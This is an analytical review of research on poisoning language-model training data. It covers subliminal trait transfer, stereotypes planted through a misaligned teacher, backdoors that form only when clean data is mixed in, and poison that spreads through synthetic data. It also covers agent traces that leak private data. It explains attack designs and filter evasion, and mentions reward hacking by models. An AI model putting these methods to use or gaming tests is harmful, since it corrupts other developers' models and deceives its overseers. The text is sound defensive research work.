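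Many developers have one model judge another's answers and use the verdicts for preference training. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether the verdicts alone could carry a trait. A neutral Qwen2.5 model wrote five number lists for each prompt. A second copy of the model, acting as judge, measured how much a prompt about loving an animal changed the likelihood of each list, the same measure that Logit-Linear Selection uses. The list with the largest increase became the chosen answer and the list with the smallest became the rejected one. The team then trained the neutral model on its own lists with these labels.

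They also trained students with the labels swapped, and a control whose judge had no favourite animal. The table shows how often, after DPO, a student gave the target animal a higher probability than the control did on 50 multiple-choice questions. If there were no effect, the figure would be around 50%.

| Animal | Judge's labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cat | 80% | 2% |
| Lion | 96% | 4% |
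| Panda | 44% | 28% |

The swapped labels are a good test because both conditions use identical number lists. Reversing the verdicts reversed the effect for cats and lions, so the signal must lie in the judge's choices. There was little effect for pandas. The abstract's claim that the effect grows over repeated rounds of training holds only for fine-tuning on the chosen lists alone. With DPO, which worked far better for cats and lions, the effect was weaker in the second round for all three animals.

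The judge's verdict could convey about 4.3 bits per example, because picking the best and worst of five lists allows 20 outcomes, though Magistrali and colleagues describe it as a single bit. In a smaller experiment, the judge chose between only two lists, so its verdict was one bit. With a prompted judge, students trained on the labels beat students trained on swapped labels on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas, so any effect was the opposite of the one intended. A judge fine-tuned to favor the animal did better for lions and pandas but still failed for cats.

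A hostile publisher can run a judge model privately and read its probabilities, so the stronger version is the one relevant to an attack. An ordinary developer who asks a judge model for a written verdict seems much less likely to pick up its preferences by accident.

### Stereotypes in stories and code

In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (August 2026), Cho, Kim and colleagues at the Korean university KAIST also used data written by a biased teacher model, but gave the teacher harmful stereotypes instead of favourite animals. The four main stereotypes were that Muslims are dangerous, poor people are lazy, Black people are more athletic than intelligent, and men are better leaders.

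The team first fine-tuned the teacher on about 6,000 pieces of reckless advice about extreme sports, which made it broadly misaligned, an effect called emergent misalignment. They then gave it a system prompt that presented one of the stereotypes as a fact and asked it for creative writing or code. A keyword filter removed any answer naming the target group, and a judge model removed answers with even an indirect reference to it. After filtering, each story dataset had at most 3,700 examples, and the code datasets had between about 6,700 and 25,400. The team fine-tuned students on these datasets for up to six epochs, or passes through the data.

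Two safety models checked about 30,000 examples that had passed the filters and flagged a few hundred. None of those expressed the planted stereotype, but one answer suggested Hitler's landscape paintings as inspiration for a short nature poem. The filters had removed mentions of the target group but not every sign that the teacher model was strange, and a developer who read the flagged examples might well have distrusted the dataset.

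The students took BBQ, a test of social bias. Its ambiguous questions describe, for example, two people near a crime and ask which of them is guilty, without giving enough information to tell. The correct answer is always "unknown". If a student gives the stereotyped answer $n_s$ times and the opposite one $n_a$ times, the bias score is

$$\frac{n_s - n_a}{n_s + n_a} \times (1 - \text{accuracy}) \times 100.$$

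The score simplifies to the percentage of stereotyped answers minus the percentage of opposite ones, because every wrong answer is either stereotyped or opposite. A student that gives 45 stereotyped, 20 opposite and 35 "unknown" answers to 100 questions scores 25. A student that guesses at random is wrong most of the time but scores about 0.

Training on stories raised scores on the four stereotypes by an average of 25.2 points for Llama, 19.5 for Mistral and 16.4 for OLMo. Training on code raised them less, by 15.8, 2.5 and 5.5 points respectively. Scores for the stereotype about Muslims rose most, by 46.3 points in Llama, but they are probably based on only about 82 questions, since they are all multiples of 1/82.

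The bias also appeared in free text. Llama students trained on stories about neither poverty nor wealth gave answers that GPT-4o judged biased against poor people 61.6 percentage points more often than the original model did. When the team tried to plant reversed stereotypes, such as poor people being diligent, the increases were under five points. Cho and colleagues take this as a sign that the method injects new biases, but the large gap between the two results suggests that it mostly strengthens associations the model already has.

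They also report that the students kept their general abilities, with accuracy changing by around 0.1 percentage points or less. These figures may be fractions mislabelled as percentage points. One is a fall of 0.03 on GSM8K, a set of maths problems with 1,319 test questions, and 0.03 percentage points would be less than half a question. If the figures are fractions, Llama's fall of 0.12 on a science test was 12 percentage points, which a developer would notice.

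### Controls and the choice of epoch

The headline rises compare each student with the same model before any fine-tuning, not with a control student trained on clean stories.

Cho and colleagues report such a control, but only for Llama. With no stereotype in the prompt, stories from an ordinary teacher raised the score by 0.9 points on average, and stories from the misaligned teacher raised it by 4.7. The full method raised it by 21.5 after three epochs, so for Llama most of the rise comes from the stereotype in the prompt. An ordinary teacher, apparently given the stereotypes too, lowered the score by 3.4. Refusals can't be the whole reason, since that teacher refused only 8.9% of the story requests on average, so the misalignment must change how the teacher writes as well as which requests it accepts.

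Mistral and OLMo have no such control, which matters because fine-tuning on apparently unrelated text can evidently change scores on this test a lot. After three epochs on maths data, Llama's bias scores fell by between 4.0 and 26.8 points, and the largest fall matches or exceeds all but two of the 12 rises from stories. Comparisons between groups give some reassurance. In Mistral, the score for Muslims rose by 35.4 points and the average for other religious groups by only 2.5, which a general effect of fine-tuning on stories would not easily explain. The team gives this comparison for eight of the 12 combinations of model and stereotype.

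The headline figures also use the epoch with the highest score, chosen separately for each model and stereotype. Choosing the maximum biases a result upwards, since even random fluctuation would produce a positive "best" change more often than not. The full scores allow the average rises from stories to be worked out at fixed epochs:

| Student | Best epoch | Epoch 3 | Epoch 6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
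| Llama | 25.2 | 21.5 | 22.0 |
| Mistral | 19.5 | 19.3 | 17.0 |
| OLMo | 16.4 | 13.5 | 15.5 |

The exaggeration is modest for stories, where the effect is large at either epoch, but it matters more for code. Llama's code score drops from 15.8 to 13.2 after three epochs and 4.5 after six, so a developer who trained for longer would have seen much less bias. The team reports no repeated runs or error bars for these scores, so the small rises for Mistral and OLMo on code are hard to tell from noise.

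### Another model's teacher, and maths

In the main experiments, each student learned from a misaligned version of itself, which someone who publishes a dataset can't arrange. When the students trained on the Llama teacher's stories instead, Mistral's average score rose by 6.6 points after three epochs, compared with 19.3 in the main experiments, and OLMo's fell by 2.7 points, compared with a rise of 13.5. After six epochs, Mistral's average rise was 1.3 points. Its score for Muslims had risen by 23.2 points, but its score for poor people had fallen by 18.2.

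The stereotype about Muslims is the exception throughout. It also transferred from the Llama teacher to Qwen3-32B, a much larger student, and raised its score by 23.2 points, more than data from a misaligned version of Qwen3-32B itself did. The other three stereotypes changed its score by less than four points. An attacker who targets someone else's model might therefore succeed with one stereotype and fail with another. Phantom Transfer's effect also varied across targets, but it transferred between model families far more strongly.

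Maths data didn't meaningfully increase the bias. The largest rise in any student was 2.5 points, and all of Llama's scores fell. Cho and colleagues argue that a maths solution leaves too little freedom to carry the signal, which fits Draganov and colleagues' finding that open-ended questions work best. But the maths data came from larger teachers, with 70 and 32 billion parameters, so a poorer match with the students could also have weakened the effect. Cloud and colleagues did pass on general misalignment through correct maths solutions, which suggests that maths can carry a broad trait even if it can't carry a specific stereotype.

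### Screening a dataset for a suspected stereotype

The theory that explains the attack also suggests a test. If a teacher wrote a dataset under a biased prompt, that prompt should make the dataset's responses more likely. The screen by Cho and colleagues measures the average increase in log-probability when a model reads the data with a sentence stating the suspected stereotype. It then does the same with 20 harmless sentences of the same form, such as one about volcanoes being powerful and unpredictable, and calculates

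$$z = \frac{\text{increase for the suspected sentence} - \text{mean increase for the 20 controls}}{\text{standard deviation of the controls}}.$$

A value above 3 counts as contamination. The screen flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones. It flagged nine of the 12 story datasets but only six of the 12 code datasets.

The results only partly support Cho and colleagues' conclusion that the screen catches the biases that transfer most strongly. It caught the stereotype about Muslims in all six attempts, but caught the one about men as leaders only once in six, even though that stereotype had the second-highest average rise of the four. It also missed the OLMo stories that raised the score by 22.3 points, while flagging Mistral code about Black people that raised it by 1.1. A low $z$ is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is safe.

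The screen flagged none of the 12 neutral datasets, but its true false-alarm rate could still be about 20%. All 12 were stories from ordinary teachers, so the experiment can't show how often the screen would flag clean code, or how it would respond to data from a misaligned teacher with no particular stereotype.

A developer would also need to know which model wrote the data. When a model from another family scored neutral datasets, $z$ values reached 6.15, more than twice the threshold. The developer also has to guess the stereotype before testing for it. Listing likely stereotypes is easy, but each extra sentence tested adds another chance of a false alarm. A long list would therefore need a higher threshold, which would make the screen miss more biased data.

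## Poisoned data that take effect only when mixed with clean data

In the Phantom Transfer experiments, the best protection was to mix the downloaded data with plenty of trusted data. But in *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) describe poisoned examples that do little when a model trains on them alone but create a backdoor once someone adds similar clean examples. The team, from the Anthropic Fellows Program and the research group Truthful AI, named the effect after homeopathy, a pseudoscience whose practitioners believe that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

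### German answers from lists of numbers

The main experiment adds a trigger to subliminal learning. The team told Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, to answer only in German and had it continue number lists for a user with a particular first name, the trigger. A filter kept only lists of integers, so the 5,000 poisoned examples contained no German. For the clean examples, the same model continued lists for users with other names or no name, without the German instruction. The team then fine-tuned fresh copies of the model and gave them ten everyday prompts, such as a request for a short story.

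A student model trained on the poisoned examples alone never answered in German, even when the question contained the trigger name. Adding 100,000 clean examples made the student answer in German 72% of the time when the name was present and never when it was absent. For Google's smaller Gemma-3-4B, trained on 15,000 poisoned examples, adding clean examples raised the rate of German answers to questions containing the name from 0% to 98.7%.

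Because a bigger dataset also means more training steps, the team tested whether the extra steps alone could have caused the rise. Qwen trained on only the 5,000 poisoned examples, for as many steps as the largest mixture, still gave no German answers. Even training on 100,000 poisoned examples without clean data produced German at most 4% of the time. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the rate was 0% when all were clean, 58.7% when 30% were poisoned, and 0% when all were poisoned. The peak rate is uncertain, since a second set of runs averaged only 36.7% at the same mix.

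For the backdoor to form, the clean examples have to resemble the poisoned ones but lack the trigger. When the team removed the names from all the data, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings, including some where the rate of German answers had exceeded 90%. They also disappeared when general instructions from Alpaca replaced all the clean number lists. When Alpaca replaced only half of the lists, the rate fell from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the Alpaca answers.

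The attack also needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. When mixed with 100,000 clean examples, 500 poisoned ones had some effect and 400 had none. With 500, adding more clean data weakened the backdoor, which had almost disappeared at 200,000 clean examples. With 1,500, the backdoor survived 400,000 clean examples.

### Bird names

Number lists rarely pass on a trait unless teacher and student share a base model, so the effect might have been specific to subliminal learning. The team ruled this out with data that no teacher model had written. Betley and colleagues had earlier fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on now-obsolete bird names from an 1838 book by John James Audubon, and the model then answered general questions as if it lived in the 19th century. The same data had barely affected small open models.

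Clarke and colleagues made 600 poisoned examples by putting the trigger name in front of requests for a bird and giving outdated bird names as the answers. The clean examples had other users' names, and their answers were birds from the same book whose names are still current. After training on the poisoned examples alone, at most 10% of answers to the trigger name seemed to come from the 19th century, according to a judge model. Adding 20,000 clean examples raised the rate to 71.9% for Qwen and 77.3% for Gemma. The extra training steps can't explain the increase, because when the training set was fixed at 5,000 examples, the rate was still high for mixtures and at most 4.9% for fully poisoned data.

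However, the judge flagged too many answers. A team member reread 220 of the flagged Gemma answers and found a coherent 19th-century persona in only 55.5% of them. Many of the others contained only old-fashioned fragments. The true rates are therefore probably well below the reported ones, though the rise is still large.

### How clean examples shift the credit to the trigger

If every question in the rosemary seller's dataset mentions a copper pan, the data fit two explanations equally well: rosemary goes with cooking, or it goes with copper pans. Ordinary cooking questions without a copper pan or rosemary rule out the first, so a model trained on both datasets learns the second.

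The team turned this idea into a simple regression, a calculation that divides the credit for an outcome among its possible causes. For the German experiment, let $t$ be the credit that the student gives to the task of continuing numbers, and $g$ the credit it gives to the trigger name. The trait has a strength of 1 in poisoned examples and 0 in clean ones. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, training minimises

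$$n_p(1-t-g)^2 + n_c t^2 + 50t^2 + 1{,}500g^2.$$

The first two terms measure the errors on the poisoned and clean examples. The last two penalize moving away from the original model. The penalty is heavier for the trigger because the team assumes that the model represents a single name much more weakly than the whole task, so the trigger needs a larger adjustment to produce the same change in the answer. The team chose the numbers 50 and 1,500 for illustration.

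With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, assigning all the credit to the task incurs a penalty of 50, and assigning it all to the trigger incurs 1,500. The solution with the lowest penalty assigns 0.96 to the task and 0.03 to the trigger. An everyday question that contains the trigger does not involve continuing numbers, so only the trigger's 0.03 applies, and the student answers in English.

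Now add 100,000 clean examples. Leaving the task's credit at 0.96 would produce an error of about 92,000 on them, so it becomes much cheaper to accept the penalty for the trigger. Solving for $g$ gives

$$g = \frac{1}{1 + 1{,}500/n_p + 1{,}500/(50+n_c)},$$

which yields these values for 5,000 poisoned examples:

| Clean examples | Credit to the task | Credit to the trigger |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
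| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

The last value looks close to the 72% in the experiment, but this is not evidence for the model, because the team chose the constants. The model does explain why unrelated data don't help. They contain little or nothing of the task, so they don't change the task's credit.

An experiment with a small network that reads handwritten digits shows that adding clean data can make a network associate a poisoned label with the trigger. The team put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7, alongside correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. After this training, the network read 83.5% of unpatched digits from 0 to 4 as 7, but only 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. It had mostly associated the label with the kind of digit rather than the patch. After the team added 9,000 correctly labelled,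 unpatched digits from 0 to 4, the network read 60.5% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7, and at most 0.3% of unpatched ones. Adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead had no such effect.

Measurements inside two of the German students also fit the explanation. In a student trained only on poisoned lists, the activations moved slightly towards German whichever name the prompt contained. In a student trained on a mixture, they moved about six times as far towards German when the prompt contained the trigger name, but hardly moved towards German for other names.

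But the regression can't be the whole explanation. Gemma learned the backdoor from poisoned lists alone when there were enough of them, although according to the formula no amount of poisoned data should be enough without clean data. With 100,000 poisoned lists, Gemma's highest rate of German answers averaged 76%, and with 200,000 it reached 100%.

### Inoculation prompting and reward hacking

A safety method called inoculation prompting can create the same kind of mixture by accident. Training data sometimes teach a useful skill and a bad habit together. For example, a programming solution may pass the visible test because its writer hard-coded the expected result. This is reward hacking, or satisfying the grading criterion without properly doing the task. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) added an instruction to the training prompts that openly asked for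 the bad habit, then tested the model without that instruction.

Wichers and colleagues argue that if a model already cheats when asked to, training it on cheating that follows such a request changes it little, so it is less likely to start cheating unasked. In four of five cases, the more strongly a prompt brought out the behaviour before training, the better it tended to work as an inoculation, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, a small Qwen model trained entirely on cheating solutions wrote correct code more often than it had before training. The developer must know in advance which behaviour to inoculate against, and small changes in a prompt's wording can spoil the effect.

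The behaviour can also return. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found that system prompts similar to the inoculation prompt easily brought it back. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that even a system prompt asking for honesty could bring it back. They note that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train its production models, but with reinforcement learning, which their experiments only approximate.

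Clarke and colleagues then tested what happens when only some of the training examples have an inoculation prompt. Each poisoned example had an inoculation prompt followed by a harmless task in which the assistant games the grading, such as by writing a definition made up only of keywords because the user scores keyword density. The clean examples had a normal system prompt and the untrained Qwen3-8B's own answers to similar tasks. Every training set had 970 examples, and every run had the same number of steps.

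| Training data | Misaligned answers, inoculation prompt | Misaligned answers, normal prompt |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (untrained model) | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| All poisoned | 6.7% | 3.2–5.9% |
| 20% poisoned, 80% clean | 15.7% | 4.5% |

(The range covers every run at every mix, and the other figures for trained models are averages.) The mixture contained a fifth as many poisoned examples but produced more than twice as many misaligned answers. One student model told a user to just wait when a four-year-old might have swallowed a button battery, although nothing in the training data was harmful in this way.

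This effect is smaller than those in the German and bird experiments. The three runs at each mix used the same selection of examples, so a different selection might have given a different result. The team also reported each run at its worst epoch, but this can't account for much of the rise, because students trained only on clean data reached just 5.4% when reported the same way.

The clean data did not have to match the poisoned data as closely here. With Alpaca as the clean data, the rate was 9.7%, and with maths problems it was 6.0%. A developer who adds ordinary instruction data might therefore see a weak version of the effect without writing any matching examples.

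Earlier work had shown only that clean data can hide misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary chat. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, 22.3% of the model's answers were misaligned if a system prompt told it to answer as a Python string, compared with under 0.4% without that prompt. But insecure code alone makes GPT-4o openly misaligned, so anyone who had tested that dataset separately would have found the problem.

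### Testing a dataset before mixing it

A developer might check a downloaded dataset by fine-tuning a small model on it and questioning the model, then add the dataset to the real training mix if nothing looks wrong. The German number lists would pass this test even if the developer knew the trigger name and used it. The developer therefore also needs to test a model trained on the final mixture. That model has the backdoor, but ordinary questions won't reveal it.

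It would help to look for features that occur in only one source, such as a template, a system prompt or a way of addressing the user, and to include each in the test questions. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a way to choose the questions for inoculated models. Prompts brought back more of the suppressed behaviour when their activations were closer to those of the inoculation prompt, and this similarity predicted the effect better than similarity in wording did.

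Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such features before mixing data from different sources, but they have not tested this as a defence. The backdoor never formed in their runs without names, which is encouraging. The method would be harder to apply if the trigger were a subject such as copper pans, because a developer can't remove the subject without losing the questions about it.

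Trusted data can still help against a preference that has no trigger. In ordinary subliminal learning, Schrodi and colleagues almost stopped the transfer by taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher.

Removing suspicious examples does not always work. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted traits of Google's Gemini, including confusion about the date. For some small sets of prompts, dropping the examples did not remove the trait, but keeping the prompts and having a different teacher model answer them did. Whether an example is harmful or worth replacing can depend on the rest of the training data.

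### Small models and purpose-built data

The most worrying version of the attack used number lists from a teacher that the team had trained to be misaligned only when it saw the trigger name. Models trained on 300,000 lists gave misaligned answers to that name up to 74.6% of the time when the same teacher also wrote the clean lists, and up to 33.6% when the original model wrote them. An attacker who publishes a whole dataset could supply both the poisoned and the clean lists, but would still have to persuade developers to train on number lists.

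Larger models may also learn from the poisoned examples alone, which would make it more useful to test the dataset separately. GPT-4.1 adopted the 19th-century persona without any clean examples, and Gemma needed none once it had enough poisoned lists. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues used openly risky financial advice as the poison, and 200 or more examples made Qwen misaligned under the trigger prompt without clean data.

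Apart from the digit network, all the students were versions of Qwen3-8B or Gemma-3-4B, and nearly all the runs used LoRA. When the team trained all of Gemma's parameters, the model learned to answer in German in all nine runs but later stopped in six. The team did not test pretraining. They took some of the poison from published research datasets but added the triggers and chose the clean data themselves. Most of the experiments used the same first name as the trigger, and none tested similar names, so it is unclear how closely a user would have to match the trigger to set off the backdoor.

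## Whether a poisoned model spreads its poison through the data it writes

Developers often use one model to write training data for the next, so a poisoned model might pass on its poison without further help from the attacker. Someone who poisoned one popular model could then reach every model trained on its answers, even those whose developers never handled the original poison. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary attacks mostly don't spread this way, and they designed one that does.

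### Ordinary poison mostly stays behind

The study assumes two developers. The first fine-tunes a model on data that an attacker has poisoned. The second collects questions from public datasets, real users or paid writers, has the first developer's model answer them, and trains a new model on the answers. The attacker does not control the second developer's questions.

The team fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters on 4,000 or 5,000 examples, 2% of them poisoned. Some of the poisoned examples expressed a low opinion of Donald Trump, gave a false value for the mathematical constant *e*, or praised OpenAI as the best technology company. The rest used five published methods to plant backdoors, with triggers meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, respond negatively or refuse.

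The team measured the spread by the infection rate, which is the share of a model's synthetic answers that contain the poisoned content. Their main finding is that this rate stayed below 0.1%, but their tables show higher rates for nine of the 21 ordinary attacks. Only one exceeded 0.5%, at 1.1%. The poisoning affected the model itself far more. In one experiment, the model gave the planted opinion of Trump on every test prompt about him, yet the opinion appeared in only 0.2% of its answers to general questions.

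The results for OpenAI are weaker evidence of resistance because that attack succeeded at most 5.3% of the time in the poisoned model, so there was little poison to pass on.

### How the questions limit infection

A poisoned model gives poisoned answers mainly to questions like those in the poisoned examples, and a second developer who uses the model to generate training data rarely asks such questions. Liang and colleagues searched large public datasets for questions related to their poison. These made up 0.09%, 0.23% and 0.24% of the questions in three searches, and their share rounded to zero in a fourth, which covered 3.2 million questions.

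Let $o$ be the overlap, meaning the share of the second developer's questions that touch on the poisoned subject or contain the trigger. Let $a$ be how often the model gives poisoned content in answer to those questions, and $b$ how often it does so in answer to all others. Then

$$\text{infection rate} = o \times a + (1 - o) \times b.$$

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on the rosemary seller's copper-pan dataset, and a second company has this model answer 100,000 cooking questions. If 0.24% of the questions mention a copper pan, the model slips rosemary into 90% of those answers, and it adds none elsewhere, the infection rate is

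$$0.0024 \times 0.9 + 0.9976 \times 0 \approx 0.22\%,$$

or 216 answers. If the second company took its questions from a cookware forum where 10% mention copper pans, the same model would produce 9,000 poisoned answers.

When $b$ is zero, the infection rate can't exceed the overlap. Poisoning the first model more heavily could raise the 216 answers to 240 at most. The team concludes that even a 40% dose of poison would never increase the risk, but this is true only if the poison stays out of the model's other answers. The 1.1% infection rate may be an exception, because it came from the false value of *e*, which the team tested on a dataset of reasoning problems that seems to contain almost no questions about *e*.

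A low infection rate can also mean many poisoned answers if the dataset is large. The infection rates are all multiples of 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 4,000, so the synthetic datasets probably had only 5,000 or 4,000 answers. In a dataset of 5,000, a rate of 0.2% is ten answers. In a dataset of a million, a rate of 0.1% would be 1,000 answers, far more than Souly and colleagues needed to backdoor GPT-3.5 Turbo, whatever the size of the dataset. The resistance that Liang and colleagues found may therefore weaken in larger synthetic datasets, at least when the trigger is an ordinary subject. More questions won't help the attacker if the trigger is a string that nobody would type by chance.

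### Experiments with more and less overlap

Other studies have varied the overlap or chosen poison that makes it larger. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) backdoored teacher models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families so that a rare string made them refuse ordinary requests. They trained smaller students on the teachers' responses to 3,000 prompts. When none of the prompts contained the string, students in all three families did not learn to refuse specifically when it appeared.

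When 60 prompts (2%) ended in the string, the Qwen students still didn't learn the backdoor. When 150 prompts (5%) did, they refused 95% of requests that ended in the string, but also 44% of those that ended in some other short string. Overlap in 5% of the prompts wasn't enough when the team put the string at random places in them. The Qwen students then refused no more often for the trigger than for other strings.

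These students learned from the teacher's probabilities as well as its text, but they learned the backdoor mostly from the text. Qwen students trained on the text alone refused 62% of requests ending in the trigger. Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well without a poisoned teacher, when the team gave them human-written answers to the clean prompts and a refusal for each of the 150 triggered ones. So a developer who checks the teacher but not the prompts could still train a backdoored student.

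*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) found the same resistance with six existing backdoors. The team trained students on Alpaca prompts, about 1% of which contained the triggers, and no student complied with more than 5.7% of triggered harmful requests. Most of the teachers' backdoors were weak to begin with, but one teacher complied with 93.3% of these requests and its student with only 2.0%. The team then built triggers from words that are common in ordinary prompts, and the attack's success rate in students rose to as much as 60%. The teacher's text seldom showed the harmful behaviour, because the full trigger was rare, but individual words from the trigger shifted the teacher's probabilities. An attacker who publishes only text can't pass on a backdoor this way.

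Developers who use on-policy distillation do give the student access to the teacher's probabilities. The student writes its own answers, and training uses those probabilities to adjust the student token by token. In *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) put a trigger in 0.5% of the prompts, about twice the largest overlap that Liang and colleagues found. Students then showed the backdoor on 31.7% to 71.7% of triggered test prompts, depending on the models. The backdoor still spread when the team discarded every harmful answer that a student wrote during training.

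They also compared training methods using the same Llama model as teacher and student, with triggers in 2% of the prompts. The attack success rate was 89.2% with on-policy distillation and 56.7% with ordinary training on the teacher's text. The result for ordinary training matters more for published datasets. It shows that poisoned behavior visible in the teacher's text can spread to the student if enough of the prompts trigger it.

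An attacker can increase the overlap by attaching the poison to a common task instead of a rare word. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) poisoned tasks such as summarising product reviews, so that the model would insert an advertisement for a shop. When the second developer's prompts included the same task, 25 poisoned examples, or 0.25% of the teacher's fine-tuning data, led the teacher to give biased answers 69.4% of the time and the student 76.9%. But the attacker needed a sample of the prompts the second developer would use for that task.

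Some developers make synthetic data by having a model rewrite web pages rather than answer a separate set of questions. A poisoned page then goes straight into the prompt, so the rewriting model needn't be poisoned. Graf and colleagues found that about two-thirds of planted false or biased claims survived such rewriting, but that it removed the less natural kinds of poison, such as text meant to make a model produce gibberish. The resistance that Liang and colleagues describe therefore applies to answers to independent questions and protects rewritten web text much less.

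### Poison designed to spread

The Virus Infection Attack (VIA), developed by Liang and colleagues, attaches the poison to ordinary text on unrelated subjects, so the fine-tuned model learns to include it in answers to almost any question. VIA raises $b$ in the formula above. If $b$ is 60%, about 60% of the synthetic answers contain the poison even when none of the questions are related to it.

The table compares ordinary backdoors, VIA, and a mixture with equal numbers of poisoned examples from each. Each figure is an average over the five backdoor methods. "Success" is measured in the first model, which was poisoned directly.

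| Aim of the backdoor | Ordinary: success | Ordinary: infection | VIA: success | VIA: infection | Mixture: success | Mixture: infection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful compliance | 86.5% | 0.04% | 89.5% | 53.8% | 82.6% | 44.4% |
| Negative answers | 83.5% | 0.18% | 48.2% | 60.3% | 93.9% | 64.5% |
| Refusal | 89.7% | 0.13% | 45.9% | 54.1% | 93.4% | 61.2% |

Infection rates rose several hundredfold, but the backdoor became much less reliable for two of the three aims. In slides for the NeurIPS conference, Liang and colleagues describe an apparent trade-off between poisoning a model and making the poison infectious. The mixture largely avoids this trade-off in the first model.

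For the general claims, infection rates reached 87.8%, but they depended heavily on the version of the attack. Four were below the 2% share of poison in the original training data, although the paper describes the synthetic data as consistently more poisoned.

A high infection rate doesn't guarantee that the second model will learn the poison, because the rate counts any answer that contains the planted text, even one that contradicts it. In one example, the model gave the false value of *e* and immediately explained that the number was really pi. A second model trained on that answer might learn the correct fact.

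There is less evidence on the second model than on infection. The team reports that VIA raises the success rate in downstream models to a level comparable with the poisoned upstream model's, but for two of the backdoor aims that level is only about half. They also trained five generations of models, each after the first on the previous one's synthetic data. The success rate of ordinary poison fell sharply after the first generation, while VIA's remained stable or rose. They warn that the mixture does not guarantee high success downstream, because the infected answers carry only the VIA form of the poison. An attacker therefore can't assume that the 93% success rates in the table would carry over to the next generation.

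The team also made the spread easier by drawing the questions for the synthetic data from the same datasets in which they had hidden the poison, though from different parts of them. VIA doesn't need questions about the poisoned subject, but it may still need questions that lead to the kind of text in which the poison was hidden. A developer who used quite different questions might see less infection. Liang writes in a later summary, *VIA* (2026), that poison in an open base model could spread to every model distilled from it. That claim goes well beyond the experiments, which used one 8-billion-parameter model.

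### Attempts to filter the poison

Liang and colleagues tested one defence, a filter for the first developer's training data that flags examples in which perplexity changes suddenly. A sentence about Trump in a travel itinerary, for instance, tends to be harder to predict than the text around it. The filter caught 87.2% of the examples from a simple version of VIA and wrongly flagged 13.6% of clean ones.

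In a dataset of 5,000 examples with 100 poisoned ones, the filter would remove about 87 of the poisoned examples and 666 clean ones. Many developers could accept that loss. But when a language model blended the poison into the surrounding text, the filter caught only about 30% of the poisoned examples, leaving some 70 in the dataset. Blending also weakened the attack, cutting the infection rate from about 58% to 23.0% for the claim about Trump and from 57.5% to 14.5% for the false value of *e*, though it hardly changed the rate for OpenAI.

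The second developer can detect the poison more easily, because it has to appear often to spread this way. One synthetic answer interrupted an explanation of faint galaxies with praise for OpenAI. Anyone who read a few dozen such answers would probably notice, and software could look for sentences that recur in answers to unrelated questions. The team didn't test this software check. It should work well against the fixed claims in these experiments, but an attacker could vary the wording to avoid it.

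A bias that fits the question is harder to filter out. An advertisement looks much less strange at the end of a product review than in an article about galaxies. Chaudhari and colleagues report that perplexity filters, bias detectors and model judges were inadequate against their poison.

For on-policy distillation, Fu and colleagues propose replacing uncommon words in each prompt and comparing the teacher's probabilities before and after. Where the two differ too much, the student learns from the probabilities for the reworded prompt. This cut the attack's success rate from 89.2% to 15.0%, while four older defences left it between 30.8% and 55.0%. The method relies on the trigger being an uncommon word that the developer can replace without changing the question's meaning, so it might miss a trigger made from common words.

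### What the infection rate can't detect

To calculate an infection rate, a researcher must know what text to look for. But a trait can also pass to a student model without any such text, as the owl preference did through lists of numbers, which would have an infection rate of zero.

The overlap argument doesn't apply to such a trait either, because a general preference can slightly shift every answer. A backdoored model may answer an untriggered question almost exactly as a clean model would, so that answer passes on little of the backdoor. De Muri and colleagues' first experiment suggests that ordinary backdoors don't readily spread by this hidden route. The backdoors barely transferred, even though the teachers and students were all Llama 2 models and the students also learned from the teachers' probabilities.

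A developer who finds no poisoned content in a synthetic dataset therefore has some reassurance that the data won't pass on rare triggers or planted claims, but hardly any that it won't pass on the teacher model's general preferences.

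## Planted web pages and poisoned records in the training of agents

When developers train a student agent on recordings of a teacher agent, the data contain actions as well as words. Each recording, or trace, follows the teacher through a task such as changing a customer's order or finding a product on a website. It is a list of pairs,

$$(o_1, a_1), (o_2, a_2), \ldots, (o_T, a_T),$$

where each $o$ is an observation, such as the text of a web page or the output of a tool, and each $a$ is the action the teacher took next. The student learns to copy these actions, including any harmful ones.

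Boisvert and colleagues, most of them at the software company ServiceNow or the Quebec AI institute Mila, tested three ways to exploit this. In the first, a supplier sells or publishes traces, some of which are poisoned. In the second, someone releases a model with a backdoor, and a developer trains it further. In the third, an attacker plants a page or tool output that misleads the teacher, and the developer records the teacher's bad action as an example to follow.

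In every experiment, the attacker wanted the agent to send private information to an outside server. The team used two standard tests. In tau-Bench, the agent does customer service work, using tools to look up and change orders. In WebArena, it carries out tasks on websites. The attack success rate is the share of test tasks in which the agent sends data to the attacker's address.

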